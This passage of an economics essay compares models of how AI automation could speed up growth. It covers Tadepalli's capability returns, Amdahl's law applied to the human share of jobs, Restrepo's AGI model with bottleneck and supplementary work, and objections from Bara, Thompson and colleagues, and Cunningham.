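capability returns = (k × horizon growth from software) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research staff) ≈ 3.45

The growth rates are logarithmic, so 0.86 means staff grow about 2.4-fold a year. For the horizon, Tadepalli takes METR's doubling time of 131 days and attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. A return above 1 means that doubling cumulative research more than doubles either efficiency or the most that people could achieve with unlimited AI help.

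He then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. The rate of efficiency growth causes the most uncertainty, and the estimates from his four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

A smaller k doesn't change his conclusion much. With the other inputs at their main values, capability returns would be 2.6 if k were 1 and about 1.4 if it were 0.52. They would fall below 1 only if k were less than about 0.38. The GDPval figures, converted to hours, give a k of 0.34, so a long enough tail could make capability the limiting factor.

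The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which Cotra's calculation for Anthropic treats as equal in importance to labour. Tadepalli acknowledges that this is a serious omission for AI research. It matters less for separate office tasks, which rarely need large experiments.

### The part of a job that stays human

With σ at zero, the upper limit in Tadepalli's model becomes Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job stays human and AI makes the rest m times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

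gain = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/m)

If people still do a fifth of the work, making the rest ten times as fast gives a gain of 3.6, and making it a hundred times as fast gives 4.8. The limit is 1/s, where s is the share people do, so here it is 5. In the example with 16-hour tasks, each accepted hour of work takes 0.2 hours of checking, so the gain can't exceed 5 either, however many systems the firm runs. Perfect reliability would raise that limit to 10 if people still spent the same time on each check.

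The same fifth allows a gain of 62 in Tadepalli's model when σ is 0.61. Which figure is more realistic depends on the job. A researcher who can run a hundred times as many experiments may not need to choose each one so carefully, so extra AI work can partly replace human judgement. But extra legal research can't produce a verdict if the case needs a judge and none is free.

We also don't know how small s could be, because studies of working time usually record what people do, not the minimum they would have to do. For example, the 57 American doctors timed in a 2016 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* spent 27% of their day face to face with patients. If only that part had to stay human, the largest possible gain would be a factor of 3.7. But some visits could be shorter, and a clinic could perhaps drop some of its paperwork without using AI.

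Even when the law requires a person, s, the share of the work left to people, can be small. If AI reads the scans and a radiologist must sign every report, signing takes seconds. If AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the company that He and colleagues studied, and AI's own work took no time, s would be 68%. But that figure describes how the company's developers worked in 2026, and they may need to do much less in future.

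Comparing similar organisations would give a better estimate. If several clinics get equally good results, the one that uses the least human time gives an upper bound on the minimum time needed. Even that clinic could probably use less, so its figure would be too high to use as a permanent limit.

### If AI can do all essential work

Amdahl's limit disappears if s can fall to zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. He assumes that computing power grows without limit, and that different tasks can require different amounts of it.

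Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy must do more bottleneck work to keep growing, unless the value of that work rises without limit. His examples include energy production, logistics and science. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality.

In his model, AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work. If only people could do a bottleneck task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew. An extra hour of that task would become increasingly valuable until it was worth using AI to do it, however much computing power that took. People may still do some of this work, but the economy no longer depends on them to do it.

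At that point human and AI work simply add up:

output = A × (computing power + computing power that human workers save) + supplementary work left to people

Here A is the output from one unit of computing power. Once computing power far exceeds what people can contribute, doubling computing power doubles output. Output therefore grows exponentially if computing power does. If AI also does science, output grows faster than computing power, but its growth rate is still constant.

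Restrepo finds no explosion unless computing power explodes, while Tadepalli finds that one is possible with a fixed number of chips. They differ mainly because Restrepo assumes that the amount of computing each task requires eventually stops falling, whereas Tadepalli lets efficiency improve forever.

Restrepo's result describes a distant limit. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 as about 10^22 operations a second, which would very roughly match 10,000 to 10 million brains. If capacity doubled every seven months, it would take about 6 to 11 years to match eight billion brains.

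How AI takes over tasks depends on whether computing power or methods are in short supply. If computing power is scarce, AI takes on tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least computing. If computing power is plentiful but the methods are missing, AI can take over a task as soon as somebody finds a way, and its output can jump. So even if computing power grows along a smooth exponential, total work may not.

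### Physical work and other objections

Bara objects that physical tasks, such as handling objects, need far more computing power than tasks like mathematics or writing. Restrepo allows tasks to need different amounts of resources and counts physical work as using both computing power and energy, so Bara is wrong to describe him as assuming the same amount for every task. Bara's objection matters if the difference in computing power is large enough to delay physical automation for decades, or if AI can never do some essential physical task.

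In his example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates aren't reliable, because he uses an estimate of the world's operations per second as if it were operations per year. The gap between them doesn't depend on that mistake. Physical work needs ten million times as much computing power, and capacity grows by about 22% a year, so the gap is 81 years. At the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for running AI models, it would be 13 years. Robots, factories and energy supplies might well take longer than 13 years to build.

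Bara finds that people keep a fixed share of income if some essential physical work stays impossible for AI. In his example with equal weights for cognitive and physical work, doubling computing power then raises output by 41%. Output grows more slowly but never reaches a fixed limit, because he assumes extra cognitive work can always partly make up for scarce physical work.

In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether computing power will keep growing. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have improved for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, companies would have to increase spending in proportion to capacity. Scarce materials could also limit output even if AI did all the labour.

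AI might also be able to do a job many years before it is worth using. Thompson and colleagues cite a computer vision analysis that found people would still be cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they think Restrepo assumes more automation than his argument needs. The economy could keep growing without AI doing everything, as long as AI could do enough kinds of work for output to grow without the rest.

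In his draft *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Cunningham makes the strongest assumption about substitution, that AI can replace people in every task, including physical work through robots. He starts with 100 million human-equivalents, about one for each H100-equivalent he expects in 2030, and doubles them every year. He estimates that doubling the effective workforce would raise output by a third, but the standard formula he uses gives 59%, because labour's share is two thirds and 2^(2/3) is 1.59. As investment catches up, output would roughly double each year until land, energy or minerals ran short.

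Cunningham argues that slow adoption would only delay this. If the economy closed 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, and potential output doubled yearly, actual output would nearly triple in five years. He responds to the objection that some jobs would still need people by saying that, in that case, AI isn't yet AGI by his definition. His reply is consistent, but it shifts the disagreement to whether and when AGI as he defines it will exist.

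The models differ so much because they make different assumptions about replacing people:

| Model | Where AI can replace people | Effect of doubling AI labour that is already abundant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amdahl's law | Everywhere except a fixed share s | Almost none |
| Tadepalli | Tasks up to the time horizon | Almost none until AI can do more tasks |
| Bara, with impossible physical tasks | Cognitive work only | Output rises 41% |
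| Cunningham | Every task | Output rises 59%, and later doubles as capital grows |
| Restrepo | Every task, at some computing cost | Output doubles |

Researchers still disagree about which assumption will hold for physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could run factories, mines and chip plants with no human thought or labour. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it might never happen.
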